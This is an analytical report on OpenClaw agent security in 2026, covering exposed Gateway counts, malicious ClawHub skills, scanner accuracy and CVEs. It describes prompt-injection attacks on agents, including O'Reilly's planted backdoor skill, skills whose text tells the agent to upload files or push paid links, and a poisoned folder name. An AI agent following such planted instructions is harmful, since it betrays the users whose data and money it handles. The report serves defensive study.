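Early in 2026, the security researcher Maor Dayan counted more than 42,000 installations and reported a "critical auth bypass" in 93% of them. Many articles cite this finding as showing that about 93% of exposed installations lacked working authentication. However, a bypass is a way around an existing login, so Dayan's figure can include installations that require a token but run a version with a flaw that lets an attacker get in without one.

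Some secondhand reports say 39,060 installations had the bypass. That is exactly 93% of 42,000, so someone seems to have multiplied the rounded total by the percentage. The figure is not independent evidence that anyone tested 39,060 logins.

Dayan's 93% figure is compatible with what Censys saw if it refers to outdated software, since SecurityScorecard found that 78% of active control pages still had one of the older names. But if it means that 93% of owners left their Gateways open to anyone, it conflicts with Censys' observation that most pages asked for a token. Censys gave no exact share and did not report testing how strong the tokens were. Its evidence rules out the claim that nearly all these Gateways let strangers in without a token, but does not show how many a determined attacker could have entered.

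### Whether exposure fell after the warnings

CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had dropped by about 53% in the six weeks to 31 March, and credited the warnings and the owners who acted on them. It got that figure by comparing SecurityScorecard's total of 135,000 with the 63,070 in Censys data. The blog considers the two methods comparable, but SecurityScorecard's total probably includes several entries for each address. The Censys figure would be a 47% rise from SecurityScorecard's count of 42,900 addresses.

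More closely matched scans also suggest that the number of exposed installations rose, though no pair matches exactly. Bitsight found just over 30,000 installations on the default port during 13 days in January and February, and CyberDesserts found 63,005 on that port on a single day at the end of March. The Censys totals almost tripled between 31 January and 31 March, although the two searches used different criteria. *OpenClaw’s 85,000 GitHub Stars Hide a Security Nightmare, Researchers Warn* reports 28,598 Shodan results in February, against about 65,000 in May.

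In February, Jeremy Turner noticed that SecurityScorecard's count of exposed OpenClaw installations kept growing because new users were arriving. When SecurityScorecard scans for a newly announced weakness, he said, the first count is usually the highest, and later ones shrink as people install the fix.

Many people who read the warnings may still have heeded them. OpenClaw gained users quickly through the spring, and nobody knows how many private installations existed, so the share of installations that were exposed could have fallen while the number exposed rose. Exposure may also have peaked briefly in February. The dated counts stop in May, before version 2.0, so they don't show what happened in the second half of the year.

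### What closing the port leaves in place

OpenClaw's security policy describes the web interface as "not hardened for public exposure" and recommends keeping it local. Doing so removes the most direct route to the agent, but also hides the installation from internet scans. CyberDesserts warned companies not to take a clean scan as proof of safety. A company usually scans its own addresses, while an employee may be running OpenClaw with work credentials on a personal cloud account.

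Closing the port does not protect against a hostile email like the landlord's. Attackers could also exploit CVE-2026-25253 on a Gateway that listened only locally if the user clicked a malicious link.

Attackers can also get in through other services on the same machine. Most of the machines in the March data accepted remote logins, about half ran a web server, and thousands ran a database. Between 10 March and 13 April, a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests on a decoy system for files connected with OpenClaw and other AI tools. Someone who can fetch the agent's credential file through a badly configured web server does not need to go through the Gateway. Owners have also published such files by uploading their configuration to GitHub, where a deleted key remains in the project's history.

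Anyone who copied a key while the control page was open can keep using it after the owner closes the port. SecurityScorecard therefore told owners of exposed installations to treat all their keys as compromised and replace them.

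## Audits of the extension registry

Owners can also give an attacker access by installing a malicious skill. Security companies and academics began searching ClawHub for such skills at the end of January 2026. Their published totals range from 49 to 1,184 malicious skills, while one scanner raised at least a minor warning about 91.4% of the skills it assessed. These figures differ mainly because the auditors counted different things, but also because they examined the registry on different dates.

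### Why a skill is riskier than an ordinary download

A skill can do harm through its scripts or through its text. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls these the code channel and the instruction channel. Scripts run with the agent's own privileges, and the text enters the model's context alongside the user's request. The paper gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address as "validation". Such a skill needs no code, so a program that looks only for malicious code will miss it.

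A skill's text can also deceive the person who reads it. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), users have learned to trust the setup steps in many skills, such as pasting a command into a terminal or downloading a helper program.

Snyk (2026), a company that sells tools for finding software flaws, compared skills with the code packages that programmers download from public registries. Both attract impostors with look-alike names. Snyk considered skills more dangerous because they inherit all the agent's permissions, can attack through plain language and can write to the agent's memory. It overstated the difference in permissions, since a package on a programmer's own computer usually runs with the programmer's permissions too. But a skill can simply tell the agent to use the logins it has for mail, chat and other services.

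### Who could publish

At the start of February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. A skill needed only one text file of instructions. Snyk found no security review and no code signing, which would have let users verify who had made a skill. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from the response team of a Chinese security company, also describes account age as the only restriction.

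Daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February, by Snyk's count. Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

### O'Reilly's planted skill

Before criminals exploited the registry, Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the open control pages, showed how little protection it offered. MITRE dates his demonstration to 26 January and describes a skill with a hidden prompt that could run any code on the user's system. According to MITRE, such a skill can prompt the system to compromise itself, so it does not have to break in.

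O'Reilly's skill, "What Would Elon Do", promised to help people think like Elon Musk. When somebody used it, it displayed the message "YOU JUST GOT PWNED (harmlessly.)", according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. ClawHub showed how often each skill had been downloaded, and many people would take a high number as a sign of safety. O'Reilly exploited a flaw in the counter to push his skill to the top of the chart.

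MITRE writes that the skill achieved more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but most of them were fake. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* reports that the false popularity drew real downloads from developers in seven countries before O'Reilly ended the experiment. Lier, in *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor*, puts the number of developers at 16, over eight hours. SecureClaw's *What would Elon do*, a third-party copy of the registry entry, lists 4,501 downloads and three installs. Although there were few real users, the experiment showed that a faked download count could lead developers to run a stranger's instructions.

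Chang and colleagues at Cisco ran a popular skill, "What Would Elon Do?", against OpenClaw and concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively". Their scanner reported nine problems in the skill, two critical and five of high severity. The skill has the same name as O'Reilly's demonstration and was probably that demonstration rather than a criminal's work. The test supports Cisco's complaint that OpenClaw did not stop a hostile skill, but a test of one skill cannot show how common hostile skills were.

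Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, later reported that the demonstration skill was a trojan that had stolen users' keys and caused "actual asset losses". That report is wrong unless somebody else published a harmful skill under the same name.

### Malicious, vulnerable and suspicious

A malicious skill is written to harm the person who installs it, for example by stealing passwords. A vulnerable skill has a legitimate purpose but contains a weakness that others could exploit, such as a secret key left in its text. A skill is suspicious if a reviewer or scanner has found something in it that needs an explanation. Yang and colleagues use "suspicious" for skills whose intent nobody can reliably determine, such as those with unexplained hidden instructions.

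ClawHub uses "suspicious" more broadly, as a label for skills that users should review before trusting. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, mentions a controller for Roku television devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The controller works as advertised, but ClawHub marked it suspicious because it also accepted commands through routes that its description did not properly disclose.

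### Koi's 341 and the larger totals

The security company Koi published the best-known count in *ClawHavoc* on 1 February 2026. Koi's Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent, and he checked every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the registry.

Koi attributed 335 of these to an apparently single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as useful tools, often for cryptocurrency traders or YouTube users, and came with instructions to install an extra program first. On Apple computers, that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent out by the month. It collects passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and Telegram sessions. Koi also counted 29 skills with names imitating ClawHub's own command-line tool and 17 advertised as connecting to Google's mail and office services. Of the six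 skills outside the campaign, three used a fake login tool, two hid a backdoor in otherwise working code and one sent OpenClaw's stored keys to an outside address.

Without ClawHavoc, Koi would have found six malicious skills in 2,857, or 0.2%. The 12% figure is therefore much better evidence of how easily one group could flood the registry than of how many of ClawHub's authors were dishonest.

Other companies confirmed the campaign but published different totals. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. By 2 February, VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics, including 314 from one account. One skill from that account contained instructions for users to download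 a program stored elsewhere, which VirusTotal identified as Atomic Stealer. No antivirus engine had flagged the skill file, because the program was not in it.

Antiy CERT published the often-quoted total of 1,184 malicious packages, which covers the registry's whole history up to 5 February. Twelve accounts had uploaded them, and two of those accounts were responsible for 90%. ClawHub had already removed most of the packages, and 3,498 skills remained online. Dividing 1,184 by 3,498 gives 34%, which overstates the share of malicious skills a visitor would have found, because the 1,184 includes deleted packages.

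On 16 February, Koi updated its count of malicious skills to 824, more than double its earlier count. The registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share fell from 12% to about 8%.

*ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found a much smaller number, judging 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) likely to be malicious. Differences in sampling dates could explain much of the gap, because attackers uploaded hundreds of skills in one day and ClawHub deleted most of them within the week.

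### Why 12% and 36% do not conflict

On 5 February, Snyk released ToxicSkills, an audit of 3,984 skills. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills (36.8%) and a critical problem in 534 (13.4%). Human reviewers confirmed 76 skills (1.9%) as malicious.

Koi's 12% counts only skills built to harm users, while Snyk's 36.8% also includes careless skills and some that work as intended. Snyk's most common finding, in 17.7% of ClawHub's skills, was that a skill fetched outside material, which could contain planted instructions. A skill that reads the news has to do this, and Snyk acknowledged that many such skills are benign by design. Another 10.9% contained a password, key or similar secret in their text.

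In a companion post, Snyk (2026) reported that 283 skills exposed their users' credentials, and stressed that these were "not active malware". The 283 are 7.1% of the same 3,984 skills that ToxicSkills covered, so they can't be added to the ToxicSkills totals.

The gap between Koi's 341 malicious skills and Snyk's 76 is harder to explain, because both companies counted skills with harmful intent. Snyk's staff reviewed only hundreds of skills by hand, so 76 is a minimum. Snyk's automatic check for suspicious downloads of the kind used in ClawHavoc matched 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. That is close to Koi's 12%, though Snyk didn't confirm that all of those skills were malicious.

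Snyk wrote that its critical-level checks caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular skills from another registry, skills.sh. The test was biased towards a high detection rate because Snyk had used automated scanning to find malicious skills for human review, so those its scanner couldn't recognise were less likely to be included.

Snyk also told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. This would be true only if people picked skills at random. Snyk's critical-level checks flagged none of the 100 popular skills, so the risk may be much lower for someone who installs only widely used ones, but O'Reilly's fake downloads are a reason not to rely on popularity alone.

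| Date in 2026 | Auditor | Sample | What the auditor counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | All 2,857 skills | Malicious | 341 (12%) |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | All packages ever published | Malicious, including deleted ones | 1,184 |
| 5 February | Snyk | 3,984 skills | Any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| 5 February | Snyk | The same 3,984 skills | Malicious, confirmed by a person | 76 (1.9%) |
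| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 skills | Malicious | 824 (about 8%) |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills | Malicious, by automatic verdict | 206 (0.3%) |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | The same 67,453 skills | Suspicious, by automatic verdict | 25,504 (37.8%) |

By the end of May, ClawHub had spent months deleting malicious skills and ordinary authors had added tens of thousands of new skills, so the drop to 0.3% doesn't measure how many attackers gave up. Koc and colleagues also warn against using their verdicts to estimate how common malicious skills are, because an AI model assigned them and people had not checked them.

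### Numbers that changed their meaning

Snyk's own headline started a persistent error by reporting "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. The 1,467 figure counts all skills with at least one flaw, and Snyk found prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. *SoK* (2026), an academic survey of agent skills, later reported a "36.8% malicious-skill rate", about 19 times the share that Snyk had confirmed as malicious.

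In May, ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026) described more than 820 malicious skills as about 20% of the registry. Koi's figures give 8%. The 20% probably comes from dividing Koi's later count by the roughly 4,000 skills that ClawHub had at the start of February.

The security company Bitdefender reported in *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* that 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February were malicious. It gave no sample size and noted that attackers often republished the same skill under slightly different names. In June, Unit 42 repeated the figure for OpenClaw's first few weeks, a longer period than Bitdefender had described.

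A study of agent skills in general found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of those it examined. *SkillSieve* (2026) attributes this figure to Liu and colleagues, and Koc and colleagues list the study's size as 31,132 skills. Chang and colleagues at Cisco cited the research, and some articles mistakenly describe it as Cisco's own scan of 31,000 ClawHub skills.

Koi used the name ClawHavoc for 335 skills with nearly identical tactics. Antiy CERT later used it for its report on all 1,184 malicious packages, including some that Koi had deliberately kept separate from the campaign.

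### What is known about victims

None of these audits counted infected computers or stolen money. Antiy CERT came closest to measuring harm when it found that 60 malicious packages still online on 5 February had 14,285 downloads in total, but O'Reilly had shown days earlier that download counts could be false. Even a real download did not always lead to an infection, because most ClawHavoc skills worked only if someone also carried out the fake setup step.

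Snyk wrote that it did not assume every malicious skill had led to a compromise. Bitdefender described how thieves could empty a victim's cryptocurrency wallet but did not document a case. The "hundreds of detected cases" it mentioned in companies were detections of OpenClaw on their networks, not infections.

Even so, the malicious skills probably had victims. Koi, VirusTotal, Antiy CERT and Bitdefender all traced skills to working copies of Atomic Stealer, and Unit 42 found one of the campaign's servers still delivering malware more than three months after the first reports. The criminals would have had little reason to keep paying for a server that gained them nothing, although they could also have used it against people who didn't use OpenClaw.

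### How the registry responded

ClawHub's operators first removed skills by hand and asked users for help. Steinberger added a report button, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three or more people had reported. Each user could have up to 20 active reports. Antiy CERT called these measures necessary but far from sufficient, and recommended automated analysis with a dedicated response team. The hiding rule also depended on users noticing a problem, and they would usually notice a password-stealing skill only after it had taken their passwords.

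VirusTotal offered to help in its post of 2 February. A week later, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported that ClawHub had begun using the service. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads the whole skill, and one of Google's Gemini models examines what its instructions and scripts would do. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It rescans all active skills daily because an author can change a skill after approval.

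OpenClaw said this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain language would not match any known virus. It also made O'Reilly its lead security adviser. ClawHub later added ClawScan, which combines the results of several scanners and information about the skill's origin into a single verdict. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

Automatic scanning created a lot of work for honest authors and for the project. In a post with figures up to 30 April, OpenClaw reported that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month. About 460 of them, nearly two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged as suspicious. These figures don't show the scanner's error rate, because the post doesn't give the number of skills flagged that month and some authors whose skills were wrongly flagged may not have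 appealed.

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners and found out why a single one would not have solved the problem. The scanners were VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive permissions. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three flagged only 468. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub had judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 7% of those, mostly because it had returned no result for the rest, but it flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub had judged suspicious. The researchers had an interest in this conclusion because they work for the registry and for the maker of one of the scanners, although their figures are not flattering to either.

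Even a malicious verdict does not always mean that a skill is malware. ClawHub gave one to a browser automation skill that advertised ways around websites' bot detection. The skill could help its users abuse other people's websites, but it did not necessarily harm the person who installed it.

### Malicious skills that passed the checks

*MalSkills*, a March 2026 study, tested a new detection method on seven skill registries. The method flagged 620 skills, and two of the researchers read each one and confirmed 400 as malicious. The researchers found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub.

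Unit 42 then looked for malicious skills that had remained available on ClawHub between February and May, and found five. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the findings on 25 June. Two of the skills posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same kind of fake setup step as ClawHavoc to install password-stealing malware. ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from a file padded to a size that many scanners do not process. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

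The remaining two skills made money without installing malware. One offered advice on banks and brokers, but told the agent to always recommend products through links that paid the skill's author. The author could change the recommendations from a server after people had installed the skill. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, letting the operator buy the token first, at the lowest price. Antivirus software would have had little to detect in either case, because the agent was following the skill's written instructions with its normal tools.

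ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. Five is a tiny fraction of the registry, but Unit 42 was documenting ways to evade the scanners and didn't estimate how many other skills had used those methods.

### The newest independent audit

Yang and colleagues published the most recent independent study in November 2026. They collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub, along with ClawHub's scan results. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had assessed. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent, reported at least one high-risk problem in 28.0%.

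To check how reliable such warnings were, the researchers tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, some from real registries and others written for research. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never blocked a harmless skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector missed 5.8% of malicious skills and blocked 22.2% of harmless ones when it used GPT-5.4, but missed 31.3% and blocked 7.0% when it used a smaller model. The researchers tested each scanner separately and did not include VirusTotal or ClawHub's combined verdict, so the results don't show how many malicious skills get through the whole process.

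The scanner with the best overall score, a community project that ClawHub does not use, caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones. In a registry where malicious skills are rare, most of the skills it blocked would be harmless. If 30 of every 10,000 skills were malicious, as ClawHub's verdicts from May suggest, the scanner would catch about 28 of them and block about 630 harmless skills.

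Scanners most often raised false alarms because a skill used a password or key, or read settings stored on the computer. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent a key to the phone service, which had issued the key for that purpose. Many useful OpenClaw skills have to do something similar.

Yang and colleagues also rechecked skills that earlier studies had labelled malicious. They removed duplicates from one collection of 703 entries, leaving 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. Another collection came from a study that had examined 98,380 skills across public registries and reported 157 as malicious. They confirmed 95 of these, judged 34 harmless, and classed the other 28 as suspicious or as risky but well-intentioned.

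## Flaws found in OpenClaw's own code

Flaws in OpenClaw's own code can expose even users who install no malicious skills. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, people reported 1,309 possible flaws to the project. Critics see the number of flaws as a sign of bad design, while Steinberger says many of the reports were worthless.

### Coding flaws and design choices

A coding flaw is a failure to enforce a rule the developers intended. If OpenClaw should ignore messages from strangers but one of its chat connections lets them through, a programmer can correct the check, and installing the new version fixes the problem. A risky design choice is one that works as intended but still creates a risk. Steinberger built OpenClaw to run commands with its owner's rights, for example, and no patch can remove that risk without removing the feature. The project uses its trust model to decide whether a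 report describes a coding flaw or a design choice.

In CVE-2026-27001, OpenClaw put the name of the agent's working folder into the model's standing instructions as ordinary text, so a folder with a malicious name could add instructions. The maintainers' patch strips certain special characters from the name. SecDim's *Dangerous by Default* (2026), an article from a company that sells training in secure programming, calls this a shortcut because the name still ends up among the instructions. SecDim would instead pass the name to the model separately, as structured data. This would reduce the problem but not end it, because a language model reads structured data as text too.

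### CVE-2026-25253

The first flaw to attract wide coverage was CVE-2026-25253. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the security company's AI system flagged a combination of steps in OpenClaw's code, each harmless by itself, that could leak the token protecting the Gateway. A researcher at the company, whom CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover* names as Mav Levin, then combined it with a second weakness he had found himself. If a user opened a malicious link, an attacker could have taken over the agent, switched off its safeguards and run commands on the user's computer.

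The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8, near the top of the "high" range, although depthfirst and CyberInsider called it critical. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies it as a weakness in which software wrongly passes a resource, in this case the token, from one zone of trust to another.

The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that the project fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January. After the update, the control page asked the user before connecting to a new Gateway address. Depthfirst published its findings on 1 February, so users had about two days to update before the details were public. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the first disclosure to 3 February, when the trade publication SecurityWeek covered the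 flaw, but depthfirst's post appeared two days earlier.

Depthfirst learned that someone other than Levin had reported the same bug. The NIST entry links to an account by another security company, Ethiack, which was probably that person's employer. Since two parties found the flaw within days of each other, a criminal could plausibly have found it too, but there was no sign of that at the time. On 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded in the flaw's official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), that a working demonstration existed and that a successful attack would give total control of the software. It did not record any real attacks.

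### The February disclosures

By mid-February, the security company AISLE was the largest source of published OpenClaw flaws. *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* (Fort) credited the company's AI system with 15 of the 73 advisories then public, or 21%. One was rated critical, with a score of 9.4, nine high and five moderate. The project had patched all 15 by the time AISLE published them, but its maintainers were still working on others that AISLE had reported. *15 OpenClaw Security Flaws Disclosed* (Pandagle, 2026) covered the 15 published flaws on 17 February.

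The critical flaw was in an extension that lets people phone the agent. A faulty check on callers let anonymous callers reach the agent and its tools. Most of AISLE's other findings were also mistakes in deciding who may contact the agent or what it may run. OpenClaw's connections to Twitch, Nextcloud Talk and Matrix each had separate code for checking senders, and each check had a different flaw. Adding chat services had made OpenClaw popular, but with each new service its programmers risked making the same kind of mistake again.

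Fort co-founded AISLE and was advertising its product, though he was fairly modest about how difficult the work was. He contrasted it with AISLE's earlier findings in OpenSSL and curl, two widely used programs that experts had examined for decades. OpenClaw was a few months old, and very few people had audited it.

Endor Labs, another security company, disclosed six flaws in the same month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* lists among them a high-severity flaw in how the browser tool handled uploads (CVE-2026-26329) and a flaw in the image tool with a score of 7.6. Two moderate flaws, each with a score of 6.5, affected the connections to the Urbit network and to the phone service Twilio. Endor Labs concluded that untrusted data in an agent often passes through several files before it does any harm, so a reviewer who reads one file at a time will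 miss the flaw.

ClawJacked was the month's most serious flaw for ordinary users because it didn't depend on an unusual extension or setting. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* reports that any website a user visited could silently take full control of the agent. OpenClaw rated it high severity and shipped a fix within 24 hours. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked flaw lets malicious sites* (2026) identifies the fixed version as 2026.2.25, released on 26 February.

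ClawJacked closely resembled CVE-2026-25253. In both cases, a web page in the user's browser could connect to a Gateway that was closed to the internet, because the browser and the Gateway ran on the same computer. According to depthfirst, the January fix added a question to the control page. A month later, Oasis Security found that the Gateway still relaxed several checks for local connections and automatically approved new devices from the same machine.

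### Cyera's four flaws

Cyera reported four flaws to the project on 22 April. The maintainers merged fixes and published the advisories the next day, according to the timeline in Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* lists 2026.4.22 as the fixed version. Cyera announced its findings more widely on 15 May, under the name Claw Chain.

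Two of the flaws were in OpenShell, one of the sandboxes that OpenClaw can use. The sandbox checked that a file was in a permitted place and opened it a moment later. If an attacker switched the file in between, the agent could read files outside the sandbox (CVE-2026-44113, score 7.7) or write to them (CVE-2026-44112, score 9.6). A third flaw (CVE-2026-44115, score 8.8) let a command that had passed OpenClaw's check reveal stored keys. The fourth (CVE-2026-44118, score 7.8) let a program already running on the machine gain the owner's rights, because OpenClaw relied on the program itself to indicate whether it was acting for the owner.

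An attacker could combine three of these flaws after getting code to run inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) told organisations to treat the flaws as a top priority and cited the number of installations visible on the internet. That number is a poor measure of how many people were at risk from the two sandbox flaws, because the sandbox is off by default. The flaw with the highest score therefore mattered most to the minority of users who had turned the sandbox on and were relying on it for protection.

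| Finder | Flaws | Severity | Fix or disclosure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| depthfirst | CVE-2026-25253 | High (8.8) | Fixed 30 January, version 2026.1.29 |
| AISLE | 15 | 1 critical (9.4), 9 high, 5 moderate | Fixed by mid-February |
| Endor Labs | 6 | High and moderate | Disclosed in February |
| Oasis Security | ClawJacked | High | Fixed 26 February, version 2026.2.25 |
| Cyera | 4 | 1 critical (9.6), 3 high (7.7 to 8.8) | Fixed 23 April, version 2026.4.22 |

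### Trust in the local machine

Several of these flaws arise because OpenClaw assumes that a request from the Gateway's own computer comes from its owner. This assumption probably explains the open control pages that O'Reilly found in January. CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked exploited it through the browser. In one of AISLE's high-severity findings, a connection to a messaging service trusted local proxies too readily. Cyera's fourth flaw let a local program impersonate the owner.

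Even then, the maintainers had not found every instance. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53832* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program on the same machine forge the identity information a proxy normally supplies. The flaw was made public on 28 May with a severity score of 7.4, and version 2026.5.18 fixed it.

The assumption was reasonable for a weekend project on one person's laptop. But a computer also runs other people's code in its browser, and many owners put a proxy in front of the Gateway. Each patch closed one way for an outsider to appear local. The same early decision kept producing new flaws, which is the strongest evidence in the record that some of OpenClaw's coding flaws came from its design.

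### What 1,309 reports mean

By Steinberger's count, the 1,309 reports came in at almost 12 a day. The project had published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 that it had neither published nor closed.

| Reports | Total | Published | Closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,309 | 535 (40.9%) | 746 (57.0%) |
| Rated critical | 109 | 14 (12.8%) | 95 (87.2%) |
| Rated below critical | 1,200 | 521 (43.4%) | 651 (54.3%) |

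Steinberger concludes from the second row that the closer a report is to critical, the more likely it is to be nonsense. He blames incentives, calling every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy". Language models also make it easy to write a report that sounds technical but describes nothing an attacker could use. Curl had the same problem. It stopped paying for bug reports in January, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the flood of reports as "death by a thousand slops". Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw could have coped with five serious reports a year, but that fifteen a day broke the process.

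Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* supports his account. It describes how the security consultancy used AI models to look for flaws in 19 open-source projects in one week. The consultancy found that the models rated everything as critical unless they had explicit guidance. A written threat model, which sets out what a project does and doesn't defend against, was among the best ways to reduce false alarms. This partly vindicates OpenClaw's SECURITY.md, which critics could otherwise see as a list of excuses.

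However, the 87% figure probably exaggerates the point. Maintainers can change a report's severity when they accept it. If they confirmed a flaw but lowered its rating from critical to high before publication, it would no longer count among the 109, while a report they rejected may well have kept its original rating. Steinberger doesn't say how often maintainers lowered ratings, so the table doesn't show what share of the reports filed as critical described a real flaw, whatever its severity.

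Even if all 746 closures were justified, critics can point to 535 accepted flaws in under four months, nearly five a day. SecDim made an early version of this argument in March. It counted 104 advisories published between 2 and 19 February, 23 of them on the last day, and compared that total with the CVE counts of two other popular AI projects. LangChain, a framework for building agents, had accumulated about 20 CVEs since October 2022. Ollama, a program for running language models locally, had about 15 since November 2023. SecDim argued that the difference was "design, not attention", because LangChain had also grown very fast.

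SecDim overstated the gap by comparing OpenClaw's 104 advisories with the other projects' CVEs, since its own table gives OpenClaw only 28 CVEs. That is still more than either of the other projects had collected in over two years, so the gap remains large. The argument about attention is weaker. LangChain gained over 90,000 stars in its first year, while OpenClaw had 247,000 after little more than three months. More importantly, companies like depthfirst and AISLE were not running automated auditors over LangChain's code during that first year. An older project may therefore have few reports because fewer people and programs were checking its code.

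SecDim's claim about consequences is better supported. LangChain's worst flaws were in optional features, and a successful attack on Ollama would at worst steal a model or crash the program. Running commands is a core function of OpenClaw and is on by default, so a mistake in a login check can expose the owner's files and accounts. OpenClaw's mistakes were ordinary ones, such as missing logins and file paths that led outside the permitted folder, but they would do less damage in most other programs.

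The number 535 is also easy to misread, because many published flaws affect few people. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026), a bulletin from 1 May, covers 31 flaws. The first applies only if an owner has added a particular program to OpenClaw's list of safe programs, and an attacker would already need privileged access to the machine. Steinberger says most of the security work addressed threats between several users of one agent, which most owners never face. That may be true of the total, but CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked threatened the kind of user he designed the program for, one person with a laptop.

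### Who decides what is invalid

The maintainers sort the reports themselves, under rules they wrote, as is normal in open-source software. Few security researchers would defend the bad reports that Steinberger gives as examples, but the rules also exclude some real dangers, including some prompt injection. An "invalid" report among the 746 closures therefore did not show a flaw as the project defines one, but its subject was not necessarily harmless.

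GitHub keeps unpublished reports private, so outsiders can't recheck the ones the project closed, and nobody has published an independent sample of them. The project has an interest in a low count of valid flaws, while people who file reports want a high one because they get credit only for reports the project accepts.

The project responded well in the best-documented cases. It fixed ClawJacked within a day and the flaws Cyera found by the day after they were reported, and it published the advisories for Cyera's findings itself. It has published more than 500 flaws, which a team trying to hide them would not have done. But it could still have made mistakes among the hundreds of reports it rejected in a hurry, and Steinberger himself said reports were arriving faster than the old process could handle.

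Steinberger also wrote that incoming reports had fallen significantly by the end of April as the project hardened the software. New flaws still appeared. In April, *Here's why it's prudent for OpenClaw users to assume compromise* (2026) covered patches for three more high-severity flaws and advised users to act as if an attacker had already got in. The maintainers of NixOS, a version of Linux, track flaws in the software it offers and list a medium-severity one that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.6.6. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, from the Chinese 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, reports that the institute's bug-hunting agent found more than 20 flaws, but these were spread over a family of products around OpenClaw.

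### The Trail of Bits review

The broadest outside review, by Trail of Bits, came out in September. It was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI started in June to help the maintainers of important open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how AI models search for flaws and security engineers review the findings before passing them on. Trail of Bits says that finding bugs has become easy, and that the harder work is confirming each one, rating it correctly and writing a patch that the maintainers will accept.

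OpenClaw published a recap of the review on its blog. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of that recap dated 21 September, the reviewers used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and human experts then checked the results. They confirmed 24 flaws, which the project recorded in 27 private advisories. Two flaws were high severity, 16 were medium, six were low and none was critical. The project had fixed everything that needed fixing, and the fixes were in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS. The LTS version belongs to a long-lived release channel for people who want fewer changes.

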